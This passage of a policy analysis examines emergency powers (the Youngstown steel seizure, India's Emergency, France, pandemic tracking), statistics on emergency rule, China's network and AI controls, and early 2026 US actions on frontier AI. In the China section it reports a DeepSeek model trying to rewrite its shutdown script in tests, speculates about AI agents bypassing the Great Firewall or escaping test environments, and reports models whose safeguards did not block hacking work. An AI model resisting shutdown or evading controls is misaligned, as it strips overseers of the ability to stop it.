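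The US government controlled scarce fissile material much more successfully than it controlled ideas, which is a point in favour of registering AI chips over classifying AI research. The comparison is imperfect because the government owned the country's fissile material from the start, while private companies already own most AI chips.

### The steel mills and *Youngstown*

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. The defence secretary swore that a stoppage would soon cut the production of weapons and ammunition. A few hours before the deadline, President Harry Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, 88 of them by Korman's count in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The companies' presidents continued to manage the mills on the government's behalf, and the workers stayed at their jobs.

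Truman could have asked a court to delay the strike for 80 days under the Taft-Hartley Act, but he had opposed that law and did not want to use it. The Defense Production Act also had a procedure for taking property, but government lawyers called it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Truman relied instead on powers that he believed every president had.

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, 55 days after it began. Truman or Roosevelt had appointed all nine justices, and Chief Justice Fred Vinson had privately told Truman that the seizure would probably stand.

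Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's opinion. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize industries, so Truman's order belonged in the weakest group.

Jackson also suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". The German constitution of 1919 let the president suspend individual rights, and governments used this power more than 250 times in 13 years. Hitler then obtained a suspension that became permanent. Britain gave its ministers enormous powers in both world wars, but Parliament could take them back. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only when someone other than the executive controls them.

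Vinson wrote in dissent that the majority's view would leave a president powerless when action was most urgent. This is close to Posner and Vermeule's position, and later events gave it some support. The workers struck on the day of the ruling and stayed out for seven weeks. According to Korman, the country lost 21 million tons of steel and arms production fell by a third. The Saturday Evening Post's *American Hitler* (2022) gives a milder account, in which steel made before the strike was enough to meet demand.

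Even if Korman is right about the damage, Truman shares the blame. In *Special Message to the Congress on the Steel Strike*, Truman (1952) asked for a law that would let him seize the mills again. The Senate refused, 47 to 32, and asked him to use Taft-Hartley, which he would not do. The Court may also have prolonged the dispute. The union and the companies had almost reached a deal on 3 May when they learned that the justices would hear the case and that wages could not rise in the meantime. The companies then stopped making concessions, and the July settlement was much like the deal they had abandoned.

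The *Youngstown* ruling limits presidents less than its fame suggests. According to an essay from the Independent Institute, only two justices explicitly denied that a president could ever seize an industry without permission from Congress. The ruling would also be a poor defence against an order under section 706, because Congress has already granted that power.

### India's Emergency, 1975–77

India's president declared an emergency on 25 June 1975, on the advice of the prime minister, Indira Gandhi. The official reason was "internal disturbance". There had been large protests and strikes, but Gandhi also had a personal motive. Two weeks earlier, a court had found her guilty of electoral malpractice, which put her seat in parliament at risk.

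That night, officials cut the electricity to newspaper presses in Delhi while police arrested opposition leaders. The government then censored the press. An official inquiry, the Shah Commission, later counted about 110,000 people arrested or detained under emergency laws.

Supporters credited the Emergency with fewer strikes and lower inflation, though inflation had started to fall before the Emergency began. Officials soon used the powers for purposes unrelated to public order, demolishing slums and pursuing sterilisation targets to slow population growth. Doctors performed about eight million sterilisations in the year to March 1977, many of them on people officials had coerced.

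Neither parliament nor the courts stopped any of this. Gandhi's party had a large majority, and many opposition members were in jail when parliament approved the Emergency and extended its own term. A declaration of emergency lapsed after two months unless parliament approved it, but an approved declaration had no end date. The Supreme Court ruled by four votes to one that detainees could not ask a judge to review their detention.

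Gandhi called an election for March 1977, apparently expecting to win. She lost, and the Emergency ended as she left office. Her defeat only partly supports Posner and Vermeule's belief in political restraints, because she chose to hold the election and could have postponed it again.

India tightened its rules on emergency powers after the Emergency, the reverse of Higgs's ratchet. A 1978 constitutional amendment replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" as a ground for declaring an emergency, required parliament's approval every six months for an emergency to continue, and protected the right to life and personal liberty from suspension.

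### France's state of emergency, 2015–17

The French government declared a state of emergency after terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015. Under a 1955 law, officials could order searches of homes and confine people to a particular area without a judge's prior approval. The powers had an expiry date, but parliament extended them six times.

The searches turned up some weapons and intelligence, especially in the first weeks, when suspects were not expecting them, but they had few direct results against terrorism. A parliamentary review in December 2016 found that more than 4,000 searches had led to about 20 investigations of suspected terrorist conspiracies. An attacker killed 86 people in Nice while the emergency was in force.

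Officials also put about two dozen environmental activists under house arrest before the UN climate conference in Paris, arguing that protests would distract police from the terrorist threat. France's highest administrative court accepted this argument, but the Constitutional Council struck down parts of the emergency law, including a power to copy data from computers during searches.

The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, just after a new counterterrorism law had put milder versions of the main emergency powers into ordinary law. These let officials restrict suspects' movements, search homes, close places of worship and set up security zones. Officials could use the new powers only to prevent terrorism, and a judge had to approve home searches in advance. The powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament extended them and then made them permanent in 2021. France is therefore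 a good example of what Higgs, Gross and Ní Aoláin fear, though the permanent powers are narrower than the emergency ones.

### Pandemic tracking in Singapore and Israel

Singapore launched TraceTogether, a contact-tracing app, in March 2020. Nearby phones exchanged codes by Bluetooth, and users who tested positive gave their records to health officials. The government said digital tracing cut the time needed to find contacts from four days to less than a day and a half.

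Ministers had promised to use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021, when nearly 80% of residents had joined, a minister told parliament that the police could also obtain it for criminal investigations. The police had already used it in a murder case. After a public outcry, parliament limited police access to seven categories of serious crime. The government shut the system down in February 2023 and deleted the data, except for records from the murder case.

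Israel assigned Covid-19 phone tracking to the Shin Bet, its domestic security service, which already collected phone location data to fight terrorism. Ministers authorised this in March 2020 by emergency regulations, without a vote in parliament. Within six weeks the Supreme Court ruled that the tracking could not continue without a statute. In 2021 the court restricted it to infected people who did not cooperate with human contact tracers. Ministers revived it in response to the Omicron variant late that year but dropped it after a few days.

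Israel's State Comptroller found that 3.5% of the contacts identified by the Shin Bet turned out to be infected, compared with 24% of those identified by human investigators. A wide search has a lower success rate and may still find more infected people in total, but everyone the Shin Bet flagged by mistake had to stay at home.

The evidence that tracing saved lives is better in Britain, where the system gave officials very little data. The contact-tracing app for England and Wales stored and compared records on users' phones. Michelle Kendall and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the app prevented about 9,600 deaths in its first year, although that figure depends on a model of how the virus would otherwise have spread. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired after two years, as Parliament had planned.

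### What helped emergency powers to end

| Case | Expiry in law | Limits set by courts | Strong opposition in the legislature | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US telephones | Yes, but tied to a peace treaty | No | Yes, from 1919 | Congress returned the networks after a year |
| US atomic energy | No | Few | No | Congress relaxed the monopoly in stages; secrecy remains |
| US steel mills | No | Yes | Yes | The Supreme Court ended it after 55 days |
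| India | No, once parliament had approved it | No | No | Gandhi lost an election after 21 months |
| France | Yes, extended six times | Some | No | Parliament moved milder powers into ordinary law |
| Singapore | No | No | No | The government shut it down after three years |
| Israel | Yes | Yes | Some | Ministers let it lapse after the court had narrowed it |

Expiry dates worked only if somebody was prepared to refuse an extension. The French National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6. An expiry date at least forces a vote on any extension, whereas India's parliament never had to vote a second time. A fixed date is also safer than having the powers end with an event such as a peace treaty.

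Courts were unreliable as a check on these powers. The US Supreme Court stopped the steel seizure, which Congress had not authorised, but upheld the telephone takeover, which Congress had. India's judges failed to protect liberty when it was most in danger. Congress, which the executive did not control, was an important check in both American takeovers because it refused to make government control permanent in 1919 and refused to authorise it in 1952.

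Singapore had none of these three features, yet its system ended in an orderly way. One likely reason is that the threat had visibly faded. When wars and pandemics end, people want their normal lives back. Terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons have no such end, and the powers governments took against them have lasted longest. The dangers from AI look more like these, since nobody could announce that the risk of misuse was over. An emergency power over data centres would therefore need a fixed expiry date and a real chance that the legislature would refuse to renew it.

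## Cross-country statistics and surveys on emergency rule

Governments have declared enough emergencies for researchers to look for patterns across countries. At least 137 countries declared one or more between 1985 and 2014 (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021, *This time is different*). By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half the world's total, had declared one because of Covid-19.

### Emergencies and democratic decline

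The political scientists Lührmann and Rooney found in *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) that democracies are 75% more likely to decline during a state of emergency. They studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, using data from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), which collects ratings of political institutions from more than 3,000 experts. In an earlier article on the research, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019), they counted 54 episodes in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. Democracy collapsed in 86% of the cases where a serious decline coincided with an emergency.

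The added risk depends on how long an emergency lasts. Suppose, as an invented example, that a democracy normally has a 2% chance of starting to decline in any given year. A 75% increase raises that to 3.5%, which is still small. Over ten years of continuous emergency, though, the chance of decline would be about 30% instead of 18%. This calculation assumes that the emergency itself causes the extra risk.

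That assumption is doubtful because of confounding, where a third factor causes both things being compared. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts and the press may declare an emergency as a convenient way to do it. Lührmann and Rooney accounted for economic development and inequality, among other things, but could not measure leaders' intentions. In an earlier edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), they compared emergencies to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may also make it worse. They estimated the increase in risk at 59% in that edition, using the same number of democracies over the same years, so the estimate is also fairly sensitive to method.

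In *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters*, Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues (2024) used data on 170 countries from 1960 to 2019 to compare each country with its own average over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences such as geography or colonial history. Democracy declined when governments declared emergencies over armed conflict or mass protest, did not change when the reason was terrorism, and improved when the reason was a natural disaster.

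The improvement in democracy after disaster emergencies looks too large to be real. A disaster emergency was associated with a rise of 0.22 on a democracy scale from 0 to 1, about 17 times the rise of 0.013 associated with having a disaster at all. A declaration is unlikely to have so much more effect than the disaster that prompted it. Countries may formally declare emergencies more often as they become more democratic, which would be confounding in the opposite direction. Comparing a country with its own past does not remove this kind of error, and it does not identify a government that was already drifting towards autocracy.

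*Climate disasters are putting democracies to the test*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, reports that disasters make democratic backsliding 1.5 times more likely, and attributes this mainly to emergency measures that governments find hard to reverse. This is gloomier than what Rydén's team found, but the two findings may be compatible, because IGCC's researchers focused on repeated disasters, particularly in weak states, while Rydén's team looked for changes within about a year.

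If the reason for an emergency matters this much, the danger an AI emergency poses to democracy might depend on the threat. An AI system that had escaped its developer would be somewhat like a natural disaster, since the government would have no domestic opponents to blame. A cyberattack by a rival state would be closer to armed conflict, where the record is worse.

### Emergency clauses in constitutions

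About nine in ten national constitutions have clauses on how a government may declare an emergency and what it may then do. Bjørnskov and Voigt score these clauses on an index from 0 to 1. Half of the index measures how easily the government can declare an emergency, based on who may do it, who has to approve, and how many grounds the constitution accepts. The other half measures the powers the executive gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending basic rights, taking property or censoring the media.

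Governments declare more emergencies when the constitution makes it easy, and also when it has no emergency clause at all, in which case they usually rely on ordinary statutes. This suggests that legal limits restrain governments to some extent, which Posner and Vermeule tend to doubt. Most declarations also seem to be lawful. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali identified 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, or about 13%. Political turmoil was more likely than a natural disaster to lead to an unlawful emergency.

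A count of emergency declarations misses governments that gain similar powers by decree. During the pandemic, India imposed a national lockdown by executive decree and Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees, both without declaring a state of emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that many governments treat decrees as a substitute for declaring an emergency. A law that made an AI emergency very hard to declare could therefore push officials towards powers with fewer safeguards, unless it blocked those powers too.

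The results on terrorism are mixed:

- Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency*, studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. Emergencies generally led to substantially more repression, and countries already under an emergency were more likely to suffer further attacks. Governments may simply keep emergencies in force where they expect more attacks, so this does not prove that emergencies are useless.
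- In *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World* (2022), the same economists found that repression was more likely to increase after terrorism where the constitution gave the government more discretion.
- Their more recent *Much Ado about Nothing* (2025) points the other way. It finds that terrorist attacks themselves drive what governments do, while counterterrorism laws and constitutional limits have little effect.
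- Rooney's *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict* gives some support to advocates of strong powers. It finds that executive discretion helps democracies fight domestic terrorism, but also that emergency powers give leaders an incentive to stir up international conflict.

To address confounding, Rooney used how specific a country's constitution is as an instrumental variable. A constitution's specificity affects the strength of emergency powers, but the method works only if specificity does not affect conflict in any other way, such as by limiting what a president can do in normal times.

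The most surprising result concerns natural disasters, where strong powers ought to save lives. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt examined up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They took account of the number of people each disaster affected, national income, the form of government and several other factors. The natural logarithm of deaths rose by 0.807 as the index of executive powers went from 0 to 1. Since

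e^0.807 ≈ 2.2

a country whose constitution grants all the listed powers would suffer about 2.2 times as many deaths as a similar country whose constitution grants none. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.3 to 4 times. Most of the effect came from the power to suspend rights.

Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that governments use disasters for their own purposes. They also show that disasters do not affect more people in countries with stronger emergency clauses, so drafters were probably not responding to greater danger. But the study compares countries within the same region rather than each country with its own past, and constitutions rarely change. A badly run state might both write sweeping emergency clauses and organise poor rescue services.

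The study also found that actually declaring an emergency made no detectable difference, which makes this explanation more plausible. If the powers themselves caused deaths, we would expect most of the harm to occur when officials used them. The study is good evidence against assuming that stronger powers save lives, but weaker evidence that they cause deaths.

### Internet shutdowns

Governments often cut off networks without declaring an emergency. Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, counted 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar and India together accounted for just over half of the 2025 total. Rosson and Anthonio compiled the figures for Access Now, a digital rights group that campaigns against shutdowns. The table lists four of the triggers. Six shutdowns count as both election and protest shutdowns.

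| Trigger | Shutdowns in 2025 | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | 125 | 14 |
| Protests and political instability | 64 | 19 |
| Elections | 12 | 8 |
| Exams, to prevent cheating | 11 | 6 |

The authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest shutdowns. When they did, they said they were protecting national security or public safety, though most of these protests were against the government or organised by the opposition.

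The total includes blocks on single apps, such as Kenya's block on Telegram during school exams, and attacks on another country's networks. Eighteen of the shutdowns came from outside the country they affected. But Access Now counts each exam period once, so Iraq's six exam shutdowns cover 36 nationwide disruptions and 16 more in Iraqi Kurdistan. Some shutdowns also go unreported.

India shows how weak a general legal standard can be. Its Supreme Court ruled that suspending the internet was a "drastic measure" that officials should consider only if necessary and unavoidable. Human Rights Watch's *India* reports 127 shutdowns in the three years after the ruling, excluding Jammu and Kashmir, where shutdowns are most common. State governments imposed 54 of them over protests and 18 over communal violence. Another 37 were meant to prevent cheating in school exams or exams for government jobs.

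In *Of Blackouts and Bandhs*, Rydzak (2019) analysed statistics on protests in India and found that shutdowns were much more strongly associated with increases in violent protest than with increases in peaceful protest. This contradicts officials' usual justification for protest shutdowns, which is that they prevent violence. Rydzak argues that a peaceful march takes much more communication and coordination than a riot, so people who cannot communicate turn to violence.

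Officials may also cut the internet when they expect a riot, which would produce the same pattern even if shutdowns did nothing. A later paper on India, *Disconnecting Dissent*, therefore treats Rydzak's finding as a correlation. Governments still have to show that a measure this drastic works, and Rydzak's results don't support that claim.

Estimates of the economic cost of internet shutdowns are rough and old. In 2016, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution estimated that 81 shutdowns in 19 countries had cost at least $2.4 billion over one year. He based the calculation on how long each shutdown lasted and how much of the economy relied on the internet. It left out lost tax revenue and damage to investors' confidence, but some of the lost sales probably took place later. In a study for Facebook the same year, Deloitte estimated the cost in a highly connected country at $23.6 million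 a day for every ten million people. At that rate, a day without the internet would cost the United States about $780 million. The true figure is probably much higher now because hospitals, shops and banks rely far more on online services.

### Fear and civil liberties in the pandemic

Supporters of strong powers can reasonably point out that many people willingly accept emergency measures. Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023), in *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, collected about 550,000 survey responses in 15 countries on whether people would give up civil liberties for better protection from Covid-19. Respondents were clearly willing to do so. Their answers also matched their behaviour, including their demand for contact-tracing apps, their donations and the petitions they signed.

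In every country, people disadvantaged by income, education or race were less willing to give up rights than people who were better off. So were people who had lived under communist governments. Both groups may have had more reason to imagine officials using the powers against them.

Alsan and colleagues estimated that raising someone's health worries by one standard deviation increased their willingness to give up liberties by 68–83% of the gap between the average American and the average Chinese citizen. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average person and someone more worried than five-sixths of the population.

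In a 2020 version of the study, Alsan and colleagues found that willingness changed during the pandemic and with the information people received, while its link to perceived health risk stayed about as strong. Consent therefore tends to fade as people feel safer, even if the powers remain. It also depends partly on what the government tells them. People could check official claims about Covid-19 against hospital figures and their own experience, but they could not easily check a security agency's secret warning about an AI system.

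Stated willingness is useful for planning a measure that depends on cooperation, such as a voluntary tracing app, and it can show that a temporary measure has public support. It does not show whether the measure works. A willing majority also cannot consent on behalf of the people most likely to be stopped, searched or wrongly flagged, who were often the least willing in these surveys.

### Whom people trust to control AI

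Most Americans want more regulation of AI but have little confidence in those who would carry it out. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. A CBS News poll found that most Americans doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI.

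Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026) asked 1,800 people in December 2025 how much they "trust the Trump Administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public". 36% answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount", and 55% answered "not a lot" or "not at all". Tech Oversight Project is an advocacy group critical of large technology companies. Naming the president probably made answers more partisan than asking about "the government" would have.

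Party affects people's answers even when the wording is neutral. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked how much confidence people had in "the U.S. government to regulate use of AI effectively" and in "U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly". *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability. A Republican was president at the time, so the change suggests that people judge a regulatory power partly by who currently holds it, even though later presidents would hold it too.

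People can distrust both government and companies. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that voters overall worried more about big technology companies than about the government, although Republicans and independents were split.

Independent experts may be more acceptable than either. In a 2025 poll listed by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, 72% of American adults said independent experts should test the safety of AI products, and 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development.

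Those answers fit well with compulsory outside audits, but they do not show whether respondents prefer targeted regulation or centralised control. Someone who says the government has done "too little" might want companies to publish their safety tests, or the state to own the companies. To find out which, a pollster would have to describe specific powers, including who could use them, for how long, and whether a court could overrule their use.

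## China's control of networks and AI services

China is the largest working example of central state power over digital infrastructure, so it is the best place to look for evidence of whether such power is good at containing catastrophic AI risk. State-owned companies run its data networks, the Communist Party has a presence inside every major technology firm, and the government has regulated algorithms since 2022. Wu writes in *Techno-Federalism* that citizens have no meaningful way to challenge an administrative decision, because the courts are not independent of the party. This lack of review makes the system centralised even where a particular rule is narrow.

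### The controls and who holds them

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, holds or shares most of the state's powers over networks and AI services. Its main partners are the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which supervises the telecommunications carriers.

| Control | Main agencies | What it mainly screens for |
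|---|---|---|
| Border filtering | CAC and both ministries | Foreign sites and apps with banned content |
| Real-name registration | CAC and both ministries | Anonymous users |
| Algorithm filing | CAC | Algorithms that could sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Security assessment of generative AI | CAC and its provincial offices | Banned political content, then discrimination and breaches of privacy or copyright |
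| Labelling | CAC, both ministries and the broadcasting regulator | AI-generated content that passes as real |
| Cybersecurity Law | CAC and both ministries | Attacks on networks and leaks of data |
| Emergency planning | State Council (the cabinet), with the CAC for network incidents | Threats to public order and infrastructure |

Traffic between China and the rest of the world passes through a small number of gateways that state-owned carriers operate. Equipment there checks each connection against lists of banned addresses and site names. It can return a false address, drop the connection or send both ends a forged signal to close it. Determined users often get round this "Great Firewall" with a virtual private network, which hides where their traffic is going. A capable AI agent could presumably do the same.

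Within China, carriers and platforms have to verify people's identity before giving them a phone line, internet access or an account for posting. This lets the police find out who wrote something forbidden, although it does not stop anyone from writing it.

Since March 2022, companies have had to file details of any recommendation algorithm that has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", including its purpose and their own assessment of its risks. This description fits a video app with a mass audience much better than a model that is good at designing pathogens.

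Generative AI services aimed at the mainland public have needed a security assessment since August 2023, and more than 300 had passed by spring 2025. A 2024 technical standard, which a broadly similar national standard has since replaced, lists 31 risks. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions about "core socialist values" and discrimination.

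Those pass marks are better suited to censorship than to preventing catastrophe. If a model refuses a forbidden question 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, somebody who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). The party can tolerate an occasional leak about a banned subject, especially if the police can trace the user, but one usable answer about a pathogen could be far more serious. The assessment also comes before a public launch, so it does not cover models that a developer uses only internally, where a loss of control might begin.

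Labelling rules followed in September 2025. AI services must put visible labels on much of what they generate and hidden labels in the file data. The CAC enforces these rules, and *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports penalties against the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI. Regulators have also introduced rules on AI companions to protect children, which took effect in July 2026 (AI Safety in China, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*).

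The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is the first version to mention AI. According to AI Safety in China, its new Article 20 commits the government to supporting AI research, supplying data and compute, improving ethics guidelines and strengthening the monitoring of risks. Agencies can base later rules on this article, but it does not specify which dangerous capabilities developers should test for.

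China's national emergency plan has covered AI safety since 2025, alongside dangers such as pandemics and cyberattacks. The State Council can also restrict network communications in a region to protect public order. Long before AI was a concern, officials cut most of Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months after deadly riots there in July 2009.

### Effects on protest and on AI companies

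The best statistical evidence on what this kind of power achieves comes from "AI-tocracy" (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They combined almost three million Chinese government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with records of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest. After unrest in an area, local police bought more facial recognition software and high-resolution cameras.

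Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects how likely protests are but is outside police control, to test whether the purchases reduced unrest. In places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition, weather that favoured protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. This is indirect evidence, since those places might also have had more police or other new methods of control.

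The contracts helped the companies too. Firms produced about 49% more software in the two years after winning a police contract than before it, including commercial products, and became more likely to export. This is plausibly because police work gave them access to large amounts of government data. The study covers facial recognition before large language models, so it doesn't establish how the state would treat frontier AI. But it does show a security state speeding up AI development because the technology was useful to it. Anyone who expects security agencies to slow AI down needs to explain why they would slow down a technology they benefit from.

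*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in six countries, from the first idea to current use. The Chinese system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police in Xinjiang use to monitor the Uyghur minority. It combines biometric, medical, location and communications data with household utility records and a database of second-hand cars. Officials can also record religious acts, such as donating to a mosque. The platform is probably the closest any government has come to Bostrom's freedom tag.

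Despite all this data, the platform seems to have used simple rules to select people for detention. This led to mass detention, whereas the argument for preventive policing depends on precisely identifying a few dangerous people. The authorities never published the results of the platform's pilot.

Sania and colleagues rate the Xinjiang platform and Sfera, the Moscow metro's facial recognition payment system, as the most centralised of the six. Few people inside such systems can veto anything, and Russian law exempts security agencies from its limits on biometric data. They also found that fragmented systems can escape oversight. Flock Safety, an American company, supplies licence-plate cameras to police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations in over 6,000 cities. Officers often give only vague reasons for their searches, and the company cannot detect abuse by its users. Nobody is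 clearly responsible for the whole network, and no single authority can easily shut it down.

Six cases, chosen partly because enough information about them existed in English, cannot show how common these problems are. The study also left out features that might restrain abuse. Still, the study is a useful warning to supporters of targeted regulation that dispersing power does little good unless somebody is accountable for each part. Officials formally dismantled only one of the six systems, Amsterdam's software for detecting welfare fraud, after audits found bias.

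### Models that anyone can download

China's rules are strictest for AI services inside the country, yet Chinese companies publish many of the world's best open-weight models. Anyone abroad can run these models without passing through a Chinese gateway or identity check, and without the huge training cluster that compute controls are meant to target.

The Chinese government could block the release of open-weight models. Because it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials did not regard these releases as an unacceptable risk. Open releases win China goodwill, customers and talent, and they undercut American companies' prices. Webster also doubts that open models threaten the Communist Party. Dissidents would need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run the most capable models at full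 capacity, and would still have to reach the public through platforms that check identities.

If Webster is right, strong control at home may make officials more relaxed about releasing open models. That control protects the party from much of the domestic misuse of an open model, but it does not protect a foreign hospital from attackers who have downloaded the model, so other countries bear some of the damage.

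Tests of two Chinese models show that the danger is real. British and American government evaluators found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, did not block offensive hacking work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the company Z.ai, completed a full software exploit in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 of 410 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. It adds that American evaluators put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the US frontier.

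Loss of control is also harder to prevent once a model leaves its developer's servers. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in tests by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% with them. People who download the weights do not get those filters.

### Moonshot's safety cut

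In October 2026 Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of the ability to exploit real software flaws.

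| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). Attackers could also already download DeepSeek's stronger model. Removing training data is probably more durable than teaching a model to refuse, because a user has to supply what is missing, but plenty of material on hacking is public.

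No official rule seems to have required the cuts. The closest measure was a draft that two ministries published a week earlier, on 16 October. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of export controls, banning the export of tools that generate malicious code and restricting those that search for software vulnerabilities. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) lists misuse and the risk of losing control over technologies among the commerce ministry's reasons. Moonshot may have acted with the draft in mind, or after officials spoke to it privately, but it presented the decision as its own.

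The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases and simplify licensing for new open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would therefore have little effect on models already in circulation, such as GLM-5.3, whose weights had been available for about seven weeks when the draft appeared.

DeepSeek published its own policy on 3 December. A model that the company approves for its hosted service will need separate approval before an open-weight release. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest open model and with leading closed ones. This is a sensible way to measure added risk, though the standard becomes looser whenever a competitor releases a more dangerous model.

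Both companies are doing what targeted regulation would require, apparently without a legal duty, though Beijing may eventually impose one. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect officials to allow basic models to be released freely, review frontier models for security, and keep the most sensitive ones inside the country. In November, the government's planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering AI from development to deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) notes that reports of the promise gave no timetable. The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The leadership is evidently thinking about catastrophic risk, but its binding rules still deal mostly with content.

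### More than one centre

Wu calls much of China's centralisation "aspirational and rhetorical". The central government can overrule any city but often lacks the capacity to monitor cities. Local officials advance by meeting central targets and have considerable freedom in how they do so. Around 50 companies were developing AI models when Wu wrote, far more than a planner would choose.

Chinese cities regulate AI differently. Shenzhen wants to commercialise AI quickly and attract foreign investment, which Wu thinks may loosen oversight, while Beijing's city government puts more weight on public services, social stability and national security. Even so, Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) promoted Kimi K3 two days after its launch. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) describes how Shanghai's cyberspace office has run its own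 enforcement campaign against generative AI companies.

Local trials let China's central government test a rule before applying it nationally, and the country's data privacy law began this way. Differences between cities' rules are less desirable for catastrophic risk, because developers could build a dangerous model even if only one city were lenient.

### Would China act faster in a crisis?

Supporters of strong central power can point to how quickly Beijing has stopped companies. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. In July 2021 the CAC ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi, days after it listed in New York. By 2023, more than 92% of large companies had party cells, which supervise board decisions. If the leadership ordered a training run to stop, it probably would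 stop, and no judge would delay the order. Since September 2026, China and the United States have had a channel for telling each other about incidents involving advanced AI.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) argues that even the strictest authoritarian state cannot hold autonomous AI to account, because legal categories do not fit it. That seems too pessimistic when the state knows which data centre the AI runs in, since officials can cut the power without deciding whether the AI has broken a law. The argument is more convincing for a model with copies in a hundred countries.

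The opposing view is that the Chinese system exists to protect the party, and that this affects what officials learn and when. The start of the Covid-19 pandemic supports both views. The government could impose a drastic measure faster than almost any other, and on 23 January 2020 it closed Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, almost overnight. But its controls on speech had helped to suppress an early warning. Three weeks before the closure, the city's police had reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had privately warned colleagues about a dangerous new illness.

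An engineer who saw a model escape from its test environment might face a similar problem, because the first officials to hear about it could be local ones whose careers depended on the success of the engineer's company.

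## United States government interventions in frontier AI in 2026

Chinese officials have standing powers over AI companies. Perez points out that Congress has given no US agency a general power to stop an AI system. The Trump administration still intervened several times in 2026, by using laws written for other purposes and by making requests that companies found hard to refuse.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal basis |
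|---|---|---|
| February and March | President Trump tells agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labels the company a supply-chain risk | The president's control of federal agencies, and procurement law |
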